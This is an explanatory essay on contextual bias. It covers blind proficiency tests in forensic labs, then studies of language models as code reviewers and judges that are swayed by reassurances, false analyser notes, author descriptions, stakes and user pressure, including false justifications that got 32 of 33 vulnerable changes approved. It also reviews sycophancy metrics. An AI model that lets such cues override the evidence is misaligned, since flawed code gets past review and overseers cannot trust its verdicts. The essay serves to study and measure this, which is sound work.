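In a blind proficiency test, the laboratory gives an examiner a mock case that looks real. The people who prepared it know the right answer, so the test, unlike a study of real cases, can show whether a conclusion was correct. Commercial tests have known answers too, but examiners know they are being tested and may behave differently.

Houston's forensic laboratory began slipping mock cases into its analysts' work in 2015. A separate quality division invents names, dates and addresses, and submits requests in the names of police officers who have agreed to this. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 mock cases and recognised 51 of them. They recognised some by the suspiciously neat handwriting on the forms, and one by fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. Analysts get a Starbucks gift card for correctly spotting a mock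 case and pay a dollar if they wrongly flag a real one.

In firearms comparisons, Neuman and colleagues report no false identifications among 143 pairs of items from different guns and no false exclusions among 386 pairs from the same gun. But the examiners called 74% of the non-matches and 31% of the matches inconclusive, which the laboratory doesn't count as errors. An examiner who called everything inconclusive would also have had a perfect record. The laboratory deliberately included difficult items, so the inconclusive rates are probably higher than in ordinary casework.

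Even without this problem, zero errors in 143 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. If we count only the 37 non-matches that examiners answered definitively, the rate could be as high as 8%. The uncertainty is greater still because many of the comparisons came from the same case. The results also describe the laboratory's whole process, not individual examiners, since two examiners had to agree on each conclusion.

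Houston's fingerprint section showed a similar pattern. In *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) found no false identifications among 376 prints from 144 mock cases, though other errors were more common.

*A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes 21 mock cases that the Dutch police sent to the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2015 and 2016. The police damaged some of the cartridge cases to make them realistic, sometimes by driving over them. They also disguised several tests as cases from Caribbean islands, and prepared fake invoices because one of the islands paid the institute for its work. The examiners took seven of these disguised tests for real cases because of where they seemed to come from. They correctly suspected that three of the 21 mock cases were tests, and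 wrongly suspected the same of 8 of 779 real cases.

All 53 conclusions in the Dutch tests were correct, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 6.8%. Excluding the three tests that examiners recognised leaves 39 conclusions and raises the upper limit to about 9%. The tests also imitated only one type of minor case, for which examiners make a short, preliminary comparison.

Examiners may answer differently when they know they are being tested. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 reanalysis of the Houston data by Scurich and colleagues, who found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a test. If recognising the test changed their answers, error rates from open tests may be a poor guide to casework, because examiners can avoid the risk of an error by answering "inconclusive".

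The finding is disputed, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. Only three of the 11 examiners spotted any tests of each evidence type. The mock cases they spotted were also not a random sample, so those cases may simply have contained evidence that was harder to judge.

### What blind tests cost

Materials are fairly cheap for most kinds of evidence. In 2018, Houston spent about $29,000 on supplies for its mock toxicology cases, mainly blood samples with a known alcohol content, and about $1,100 on supplies for mock cases in all other disciplines. Commercial tests for those other disciplines cost about $26,000. Staff time is a bigger expense, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme on this scale needs at least two full-time employees.

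The laboratory also needs help from the police, who supply confiscated guns and drugs and give it access to their records system. Convincing test evidence is hard to make. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory, told Undark that his staff have been trying to create bullets that look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall. Gardner and Neuman (2023), in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, describe the adoption of blind testing as slow, despite repeated official recommendations.

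The people who prepare the tests make mistakes too. One Houston analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

Rare errors are the hardest to measure this way. A laboratory would need about 3,000 error-free comparisons of non-matching items to show with 95% confidence that its false-identification rate was below 0.1%. Houston's firearms section completed 143 in five and a half years, so at that pace it would need more than a century.

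## Do irrelevant cues also move language models?

Contextual bias is easier to test in a language model than in a fingerprint examiner. An examiner might recognise a print from an old case, but a model in a fresh conversation remembers nothing of earlier runs, so researchers can give it the same material many times and change only the accompanying story. In the closest equivalents of the forensic experiments, the model judges whether computer code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Researchers usually know the answer because programmers later found and patched the flaw. The patched version also makes a good comparison, since it is almost the same code without the flaw.

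### Telling the model that the code is safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. Some instructions were neutral, while others suggested or asserted that the code was faulty or safe. The table gives the percentage of files each model flagged as vulnerable, first with neutral instructions and then with the strongest reassurance, which said that a specific type of vulnerability was absent.

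| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 → 3.6 | 96.8 → 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 → 8.5 | 68.4 → 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 → 53.8 | 95.2 → 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 → 75.5 | 95.7 → 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 → 79.4 | 92.8 → 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 → 88.8 | 88.0 → 71.2 |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 changed much less, and its 7-point drop in detections was not statistically significant. Telling the models that the code was faulty made little difference for most of them because they already flagged almost every file.

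### The author, the stakes and an earlier verdict

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested less direct cues on eight models, using 435 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Some prompts described the code's author. When the author was described as a first-time contributor with a history of inefficient work rather than a productive regular, Llama 3.3 flagged 46 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and 45 points more of the patched code. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about the same amount of code regardless of the author, or slightly more when the author was described as a security expert.

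Resistance to one cue didn't carry over to others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and 32 points more of the patched code when told that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable than when told it had marked the code as safe. GPT-5.2 moved about 10 points in the opposite direction.

Shahriar and colleagues also report that the code's stated author had little overall effect on Sonnet because two opposing effects largely cancelled out. When the code was credited to an expert instead of a junior developer, Sonnet missed 12 vulnerabilities it otherwise caught, and caught 15 it otherwise missed. But without a baseline for how often Sonnet changes its verdict on an identical prompt, those 27 changes could be noise.

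These cues are arguably relevant. A decent tool's verdict is evidence, and a beginner's code may well contain more mistakes. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a cue that only made a model look harder would not have raised more false alarms, because closer inspection of sound code finds nothing. That is a good argument against closer inspection as the explanation, but the models may instead have adjusted their starting odds. A Bayesian reviewer who expects more flaws from beginners will flag more of their code, including sound code. This is still a problem if the overseer wants to know what the code alone shows, just as it is when a forensic examiner takes a confession into account. A history of slow code is also weak grounds for a shift of 46 points.

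A sentence about the stakes had the most consistent effect. All eight models flagged less of the vulnerable code, by 14 to 36 points, when the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays than when it warned that a missed vulnerability could lead to a breach. This effect is also the easiest to defend, because a reviewer who hears that false alarms cause delays can reasonably demand stronger evidence before raising one. The stakes shouldn't change a model's estimate of how likely the code is to be vulnerable, but the researchers asked only for a verdict, so the results don't show whether that estimate changed.

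### Flagging less or seeing less

A language model that misses more vulnerabilities after a reassuring message may require stronger evidence before flagging anything, like the examiner in Thompson's model whose threshold moves. Or it may have become worse at telling vulnerable code from sound code. False alarms help to separate these explanations, because they should fall along with detections if only the threshold has moved.

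Flags on patched files fell in both experiments. In the table above, patched files lost about as many flags as vulnerable ones, or more. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, Shahriar and colleagues found that each one-point increase in the percentage of vulnerable code flagged came with an increase of about one point for patched code.

Flagging more functions as vulnerable didn't mean better analysis either. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe until the prompt credited them to a security expert. It then flagged all nine but identified the real flaw in only two.

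However, neither experiment could easily have detected a loss of discrimination, because the models had little to begin with. Half of the functions in Shahriar and colleagues' main comparison were vulnerable, so about 50% of a model's flags would be correct if it flagged functions at random. Between 49% and 55% of the models' flags were correct, whatever the cue. With neutral instructions, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones. These results don't rule out that a misleading message could make a good analyst worse at telling the two apart.

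Reassurance may have harmed the two strongest models in the table less than the raw detections suggest. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand whether each detection named the actual vulnerability. Their figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the real flaw in about 41% of vulnerable files with neutral instructions and 44% with reassurance, while Opus 4.5 found it in about 52% and 55%. Many of the flags these models dropped had been raised for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, found only eight of the 247 real flaws after being reassured.

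As with fingerprints, context affected hard cases more. Information about the author changed the detection rate by an average of 17 points for flaws that can be found only by following how the program behaves, and by 9 points for flaws with an obvious signature.

### Trusting a tool's all-clear

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested specific claims that models could check by reading the code in front of them, unlike a blanket claim that the code is safe. They built a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and had it list the risky operations in a function and the checks protecting each one. They then falsified some of its notes, either by reporting a missing check as present (a false assurance) or by reporting an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

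False assurances misled the models more than false alarms did. In the confirmatory test on seven models, false assurances made them call vulnerable code safe 11 points more often on average. False alarms backfired: the models called patched code vulnerable 6 points less often. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, vulnerability detection rates were each 19 points lower with false assurances than with true notes. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the whole study.

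The models' answers suggest why. When a note said a check was missing, the models tended to look for it, and found it. When a note said a check was present, they more often just repeated the claim. A DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually have caught both kinds of error.

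The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, so the models had some reason to trust it. But that description also applied to the alarms, which the models checked anyway. An AI analyst in the drug plant might similarly investigate a note that an instrument had failed calibration but accept a note that it had passed.

Liu and Gao argue that a simple change in willingness to flag can't explain these results, since it would make models follow both kinds of claim about equally. Unlike a blanket reassurance, a false claim that a check exists can only be about code that lacks the check, so it hides real flaws without reducing false alarms elsewhere. A review system that receives such claims becomes worse at telling vulnerable code from sound code.

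Telling the DeepSeek model to treat the assurances as claims to verify initially raised its accuracy by 18 points when the assurances were false, but on new functions the gain was about 7 points and not statistically significant. A separate checking step worked better. When the model first checked every claim in its own call and was then told which ones the code contradicted, its accuracy rose from 54% to 66% on functions the researchers had not used to develop the method. The gain for a second model, Qwen-Plus, was half as large and could have been due to chance.

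### Earlier answers in the same conversation

A model's own earlier answers are context too. To save money, a drug company might put many batches through one conversation, so that the analyst reads its last ten verdicts before giving the next. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested a similar setup on 12 models with about 84,000 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

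A model's usual answer after a history differed from its usual fresh answer in 15.3% of cases. Some of those differences are probably noise, and Temkit didn't measure how often two sets of fresh runs would disagree. But the models were fairly consistent in fresh conversations, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the differences. The effect was about twice as large on questions a model already answered very inconsistently as on questions it always answered the same way.

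Earlier verdicts could be legitimate evidence if they showed that most items in a batch were bad. In that case, 50 verdicts should have more influence than five, but they had about the same influence.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Temkit concludes that histories of "no" pull models towards "no". But the paper scores those histories by how much more often the model says "no" afterwards, and the average score was −0.11, so by that definition the model said "no" less often. In a follow-up on code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B also became more likely to begin their answers with "yes", whichever answer had dominated the history.

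In a further test, three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, ordered from clearly good to borderline to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14, which is about where the clearly bad items begin. Temkit describes this as drift caused by the models' own earlier answers, but an unbiased judge would also go from "yes" to "no" because the items got worse. The sorted order produced no significant overall bias compared with the answers the models gave in fresh conversations.

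When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the rise disappeared, as it would for any competent judge. But the answers still shifted significantly overall from those given in fresh conversations, so this test gives little reason to think that mixing items removes bias. Starting a fresh conversation for each item, which Temkit also recommends, is safer.

### Does more evidence protect against pressure?

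If irrelevant context influences a model most when the model is unsure, more evidence might protect it. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using 770 claims from US government climate assessments. They asked 19 models how confident the assessments' authors were in each claim, from very high to low. Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added a summary of the evidence, then the remaining research gaps, and finally the authors' explanation of their confidence. In three-quarters of the conditions, a user also pushed for a wrong rating at the far end of the scale.

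The table shows the percentage of correct ratings when the user said that researchers supported the wrong one.

| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

The evidence summary helped two of these models and hurt the other two. All four did best with the confidence explanation, but it states the authors' confidence in the same standard terms as the possible answers, so a model could often copy the rating from it. Even with this explanation, Llama and Gemma were wrong about half the time.

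The research gaps are harder to interpret. The authors had high or very high confidence in 76% of the claims, so the user was usually pushing for "low", and gaps in the research are a real reason for lower confidence. Some of the movement in that column may be an overreaction to evidence. The users' messages also ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so they contained an instruction as well as an opinion. A model that followed the instruction might have changed the rating it reported without changing its judgment.

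Steadiness under pressure can be misleading too. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, was right on 54.2% of the bare claims both with and without the appeal to researchers. But 53.9% of the claims were rated "high", so a model that ignored the question and always answered "high" would have scored almost the same, with or without the appeal.

### Messages that models ignore

Some misleading text has little effect. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026), Liu and Gao tested false comments inside code, such as a claim that a security team had already approved it. The comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples, but the test could have missed a small effect. If the comments had made a model miss five vulnerabilities it otherwise caught, and catch no new ones, the change would still have fallen just short of statistical significance.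 Liu and Gao also cite a study called ALIBI, in which comments containing invented safety claims did get vulnerable code past AI detectors.

Blunt claims also failed against two widely used review tools. Alexopoulos and colleagues submitted code changes that would reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities. Asserting authority or correctness gave no lasting advantage in 264 attempts and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. Longer justifications, written for each change, eventually won approval for 32 of the 33, but these made false claims about the code rather than adding irrelevant context. When the researchers removed the accompanying text, the tools again caught every vulnerability they had caught without any persuasion.

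Telling models to ignore irrelevant cues may not be enough. When Shahriar and colleagues combined several reassuring cues in a simulated review system, models missed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected. Asking the models to ignore everything except the code did not solve the problem.

The most dramatic results come from models that a company would be unlikely to choose now. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 are old, and none of the models in the climate experiment has more than 32 billion parameters. Newer models are often, but not always, steadier. Sonnet 5 is newer than any Claude model in these experiments, yet it readily took up users' suggestions in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. The most recent models here are the Chinese ones that Liu and Gao ran with reasoning modes switched off in their confirmatory test. Several of these date from mid-2026. None of the experiments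 includes the strongest models of late 2026.

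## How can an experiment separate the effect of evidence from that of pressure?

Many tests of sycophancy challenge a model's answer and count how often the model changes it. That count includes cases where the model found its own mistake as well as cases where it gave in.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 11 frontier models short conversations containing a question, an answer and pushback from the user, and ran each conversation again with only the pushback deleted. On arithmetic problems, pushback often made Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo the calculation. The share of its replies with written working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for four of the six civil wordings, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Haiku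 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. On long problems, it also changed its answer up to 26% of the time without pushback.

The count also depends on how the user pushes back. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated an opposing opinion than when the user didn't push back, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that named no alternative. For Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge added 22. GPT-5-mini therefore looks more sycophantic than Haiku 4.5 under the first wording and less so under the second.

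Models change their answers more often when they are unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked each question 50 or 100 times before suggesting a wrong answer. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted the suggestion 7% of the time if its earlier answers had all agreed and 77% if they hadn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Under Bayes' rule, an unsure reasoner should change its answer more readily, so some of this switching could be warranted, though 77% seems high for a suggestion given without a reason.

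Comparing two kinds of pushback helps only if they differ in only one respect. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, found that models gave in more often when the user objected before they answered than when the user objected afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones did not, so they wrote late objections that did. Across five tests, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, models gave in more often to the late ones in three of the five tests.

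### Crossing evidence with pressure

BeliefScope, which Guo and Cui published in October 2026, uses separate controls for evidence and pressure. Every scenario has one fixed proposition, for example that a patient should receive antibiotics. In that scenario, the evidence is a new culture that grows a harmful bacterium, along with signs of infection in one part of the lung. Its control is a note that the file already contains a provisional decision to prescribe, which also favors prescribing but reports no new finding. The pressure is a message from the clinic director, who expects a prescription before the holiday closure. Its control is a message from the director asking only to receive the decision once the panel has recorded it.

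The model judges four versions of the case, covering every combination of the two influences and their controls. Suppose the drug company does this with its own analyst, using the calibration log as evidence and the manager's plea as pressure. The analyst reports these probabilities that the batch is clean:

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence** | 30 | 45 |
| **Evidence** | 60 | 70 |

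The evidence effect, E, is the average of what the evidence adds without pressure and what it adds with pressure. The pressure effect, P, is the average of what pressure adds without the evidence and what it adds with the evidence.

E = ½ × [(60 − 30) + (70 − 45)] = 27.5

P = ½ × [(45 − 30) + (70 − 60)] = 12.5

E and P always add up to the whole change, which here is 40 points, from 30 to 70. An overseer who saw only the real case, in which the manager sent the log and the plea together, would see that rise but couldn't tell that pressure accounted for almost a third of it.

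Neither number measures whether the analyst gave the evidence the right weight. If the log is ten times likelier when the batch is clean, as assumed earlier, it should raise the analyst's estimate from 30% to 81%, but it raised it only to 60%. The plea then raised it to 70%, closer to the right figure but for a bad reason. Because P is an average, it can also hide whether having the log protects the analyst from pressure. P would still be 12.5 if the plea added 25 points without the log and nothing with it.

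Besides probabilities, Guo and Cui asked for a judgement (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommended action on a five-step scale. For the judgement and the action, they compared every run in one condition with every run in the other. The effect is the share of pairs in which the answer moved towards the favoured conclusion minus the share in which it moved away, so it lies between −1 and 1. The evidence and pressure supported the proposition in half of the 36 scenarios and opposed it in the other half. The table gives the results with 95% intervals.

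| Model and type of answer | Evidence effect E | Pressure effect P |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, probability (points) | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, judgement | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Llama3.1-8B, probability (points) | 0.6 (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 (−13.8 to −3.5) |
| Llama3.1-8B, judgement | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
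| Llama3.1-8B, action | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

Qwen responded more to evidence than to pressure when it judged the proposition, but more to pressure when it recommended an action. A company might therefore get a sound answer when it asks whether a batch is clean, but an answer swayed by pressure when it asks whether to release the batch.

The models may also have misread some of the questions. On average, new evidence made both models recommend the action more strongly even when the evidence was against it, so the effects in the two halves of the scenarios cancelled out. Llama's probabilities showed a similar pattern. A model that reported how strong the evidence was but ignored which side it favoured would produce this pattern. Guo and Cui tried a clearer question on 12 of the scenarios, and it reversed the direction of Gemma3-12B's response to evidence about negated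 propositions. Llama's answers to a proposition and to its negation were inconsistent with each other under both wordings.

### Movement against the pressure

Llama's pressure effect of −8.6 means that its probabilities moved away from what the person in the scenario wanted. Its answer still depended on a message that should make no difference, even though the shift may look like independence. A manager who noticed the pattern could get a batch passed by insisting that it was contaminated. Moving against a plea would be warranted if managers pleaded more often for bad batches, but Guo and Cui wrote their messages to carry no such information.

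Their summary score, E − P, goes up when a model fails in this way, because P is negative when the model moves against the pressure. Llama scored 9.2 for its probabilities, almost entirely for this reason. Guo and Cui therefore also measured how far pressure moved the answer in either direction. When they told Gemma not to change its judgement just because of someone's authority, urgency or preferred conclusion, P fell by 9.0 points but total movement grew by 6.7. So the instruction seems to have reversed some of the movement instead of preventing it.

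A combined instruction, which also told the model to update on relevant new facts, worked better. It raised Gemma's response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 43.9. The estimates for Qwen and Llama were also positive, but their intervals included zero.

Noise always inflates the measure of total movement. Even without pressure, two of Llama's answers to an identical prompt would differ by roughly 13 points on average. Gemma was much more consistent, so noise is a less likely explanation for its result.

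### Same model, different settings

The choice of control changed the direction of one result. In an earlier control message, the clinic director asked the panel to record whatever the materials supported. Pressure had an effect of −0.13 on Qwen's judgements compared with that message, but +0.08 compared with the message that only asked to receive the decision. The earlier message wasn't a neutral baseline, because it instructed the panel to follow the evidence.

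Decoding, the procedure by which a model's software picks each word, mattered even more. Guo and Cui tested the controls with Qwen's original settings, but for the main comparison they gave Qwen and Llama identical settings and turned reasoning off. For recommended actions, Qwen's E − P was +0.30 with the original settings and −0.22 with the shared ones. The pressure effect was similar in both (0.26 and 0.18). Adding it to E − P gives an evidence effect of about 0.56 with the original settings and −0.04 with the shared ones. Turning reasoning off might explain the drop, though Guo and Cui did not isolate the cause. A company that wants to know how its analyst behaves should test it with the settings it uses every day.

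The paper's simulations add the requirement that testers apply pressure in both directions. If the manager only argues that batches are clean, a tester can't distinguish an analyst that follows the manager from one that says "clean" more often under pressure in either direction.

### Comparing the user with a third party

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares its effect with that of someone else's opinion. The model receives the same information with no opinion, with the opinion of a third party who has a randomly chosen first name, or with the user's opinion. The tasks are to predict how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people would find a behaviour socially acceptable.

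Their measure of sycophancy is the extra movement when the opinion comes from the user:

log(odds with the user's opinion) − log(odds with the third party's opinion)

Undoing the logarithm turns this into a multiplier on the odds, like a likelihood ratio. On average, saying "I believe" instead of attributing the opinion to a third party multiplied the odds by a further 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The user's opinion multiplied GPT-4o-mini's odds by 1.49 compared with no opinion, but a third party's opinion already multiplied them by 1.38. A researcher using a simple before-and-after test would have attributed the whole 1.49 to sycophancy.

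The other measure checks a model against its own stated probabilities. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is before it sees the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence, and the error is the difference between that probability and the one it states. The researchers summarise the errors by their root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight, and calculate how much an opinion changes this value.

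If the drug analyst starts out 80% confident that the batch is contaminated, and then reads a log that is ten times more likely if the batch is clean, its confidence should fall to 29%. If it says 29% without the manager's opinion and 15% with it, the opinion has added 14 points of error. If it instead says 50% without the opinion and 35% with it, the opinion has moved it towards the manager's view just as clearly, but has reduced its error from 21 points to 6. Atwell and colleagues call such an improvement right for the wrong reason.

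This is one reason the overall results look mixed. The user's opinion changed the error by between −3 and +6 points, depending on the model. Another problem is that the models were far from consistent even without an opinion, with errors ranging from 20 points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B.

Atwell and colleagues also report that error rose when a model's probability was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further. Raising an estimate that is already too high always increases its error, so only the size of the increase is informative.

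### Calibration and training

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce the inconsistency by calibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities to match how often the outcomes occur. Adjusting only the starting beliefs increased the error, but adjusting the odds of the final beliefs by the same factor reduced it significantly.

That improvement doesn't mean the models weighed evidence any better. Suppose batches that the analyst calls 80% likely to be contaminated are contaminated only 60% of the time. Correcting this lowers the starting odds from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 0.375, and the method multiplies the final odds by the same factor. If the analyst said 50% when Bayes' rule required 29%, its adjusted answer is 27% and the new requirement is 13%. The gap shrinks from 21 points to 14, but the analyst's odds are still about 2.5 times what Bayes' rule requires. The same arithmetic explains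 why calibration left the sycophancy scores almost unchanged.

Training had a larger effect, though the researchers tried it only on Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trains the model on its own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. BayesDPO trains it to prefer whichever of two possible answers is closer to the rule. Both methods significantly reduced the error. The extra factor for the user's opinion fell from 3.2 to 1.13 with BayesSFT and to 1.5 with BayesDPO.

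After BayesSFT, however, the model deferred more to third parties. A stranger's opinion had almost no effect on the original model's odds but multiplied the trained model's by 1.9. The user's opinion still multiplied the odds by 2.2 compared with no opinion, down from 3.2 before training. When the researchers averaged five random answers instead of using one deterministic answer, the effect of the user's opinion compared with no opinion rose from 1.7 to 2.2 after BayesSFT and fell to 1.4 after BayesDPO. BayesSFT made the model treat the user more like everyone else, but that does not necessarily mean it resists unsupported opinions.

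### Is a third party a fair control?

The result depends on who the third party is. A plant manager who has inspected a batch knows more about it than a stranger called Emma, so the manager's opinion deserves more weight, and counting the whole difference as sycophancy would overstate the analyst's sycophancy. The comparison can also understate it. Atwell and colleagues expect that mentioning one outsider's view, with no dissent, may hint at what the user thinks. In that case, the control already contains some sycophancy, and subtracting it makes the user's influence look too small.

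Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed a credible outside source more often than either. If the control were an expert instead of a neutral third party, the same models would appear to give the user too little weight.

Deference to users is at least partly separate from deference to other sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) suppressed the internal signals associated with each in three families of open-weight models. Suppressing the source signal reduced compliance with sources by 65 to 80 points, while suppressing the user signal reduced it much less. The pattern was reversed for agreement with users, which depended more on the user signal. If an experiment subtracts one kind of deference from the other, the difference may therefore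 not measure an extra amount of the same thing.

Adding an opinion to BASIL's prompts also changes the evidence from an established fact into someone's reason. The main version without an opinion asks the model to suppose "we know" that the evidence is true, while the versions with an opinion say that someone believes in the outcome "because" the evidence is true. Comparing the user's opinion with the third party's avoids this problem, since both versions use "because", but the error results above compare the user's opinion with no opinion.

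A drug company could match the two versions more closely by describing the same manager in both. One message would read "The plant manager inspected the batch and thinks it is clean", and the other "I'm the plant manager. I inspected the batch and I think it is clean". The manager's knowledge would then be the same in both, and only their role in the conversation would change.

### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

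Researchers can compute the Martingale Score from a record of beliefs before and after revision, without a third party or added pressure. The score rests on the principle that rational reasoners can't predict which way their own beliefs will move on average, because if they could, they should already have revised them.

The calibration log shows why. Before opening it, the analyst is 80% sure of contamination. With the earlier figures, there is a 14% chance that the log shows a fault, which would lower the belief to about 29%, and an 86% chance that it shows none, which would raise the belief to about 88%. The average is

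0.14 × 29 + 0.86 × 88 ≈ 80

The analyst should expect either a large fall or a small rise, and the two balance exactly.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test over many questions. They fit a straight line,

change in belief = a + M × starting belief

and the slope M is the score. It should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves 6 points further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

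They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. Forecasts were less accurate when scores were worse, and at a score of about 0.04 they were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

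### What the score misses

The score could miss the manager's influence. Suppose a plea lowers every estimate of contamination by 15 points, whatever the analyst believed before. The fitted line shifts down but stays flat, so M is zero. An overseer would have to look at the average movement, a, as well as the slope.

Selected evidence is even harder to detect. The judge who faced the prosecutor's carefully chosen investigation would get a perfect score, because she updated correctly and her beliefs still averaged the original 30%.

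A positive score can also come from an analyst that starts out underconfident and then learns from evidence. The balance in the log example holds only if the analyst's starting probabilities are about right. If an analyst says 60% for batches of which 90% are contaminated, it will usually move up as good evidence arrives. If it says 40% for batches of which only 10% are contaminated, it will usually move down. These shifts look like entrenchment, but the analyst is responding to the evidence as it should. Underconfidence probably isn't the main explanation for the forecasting result, since this kind of learning should make predictions better.

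Noise in the first reading pushes the score the other way, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. Suppose an analyst's true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points across batches, and its first readings are as noisy as Llama's were in BeliefScope. A perfect Bayesian would then score about −0.18, which could easily hide entrenchment of the size that He and colleagues found.

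They studied only the models' own reasoning, without new evidence from outside, and left evaluating sycophancy for later work. One small comparison suggests the score may not be sensitive to sycophancy. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too sycophantic scored 0.070 on the Reddit questions, and a version from a week later scored 0.067, though the instructions differed slightly between the two tests.

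### Repeated runs, and what counts as evidence

With all three methods, noise can look like an effect. If the drug analyst's answers varied as much as Llama's, its pressure effect of 12.5 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points with three runs of each of the four versions, so the true effect could be zero. Twenty runs of each would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

Making the model deterministic doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives way in 20% of runs will appear never to do so if the tester records only its most likely answer. A deterministic run can also exaggerate the effect. In BASIL, Llama 3.2 1B gave the user's opinion an extra factor of 3.2 in a single deterministic run, but 1.4 in the test with five random runs.

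Experimenters also have to decide what counts as evidence. Guo and Cui had two automatic judges rate every message for relevance and pressure before the experiment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the evidence messages averaged 4.8 for relevance and the pressure messages averaged 1.2. The note about a provisional prescription, which was supposed to contain no evidence, averaged 1.8. That rating seems fair, since a provisional decision suggests that somebody had a reason for it. It also means BeliefScope may slightly understate the effect of evidence.

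A language model wrote the evidence for two of BASIL's three tasks. Human annotators rated 92% of a sample as high quality for the moral questions, but only 77% for the conversations. BASIL's check against Bayes' rule can't replace human judgement of the evidence. An analyst that treated the launch date as ten-to-one evidence for a clean batch, and updated accordingly, would have no error under this check. The Martingale Score doesn't use labels, but an overseer would still need to know whether logs or pleas had arrived between the two readings to interpret a score of zero.

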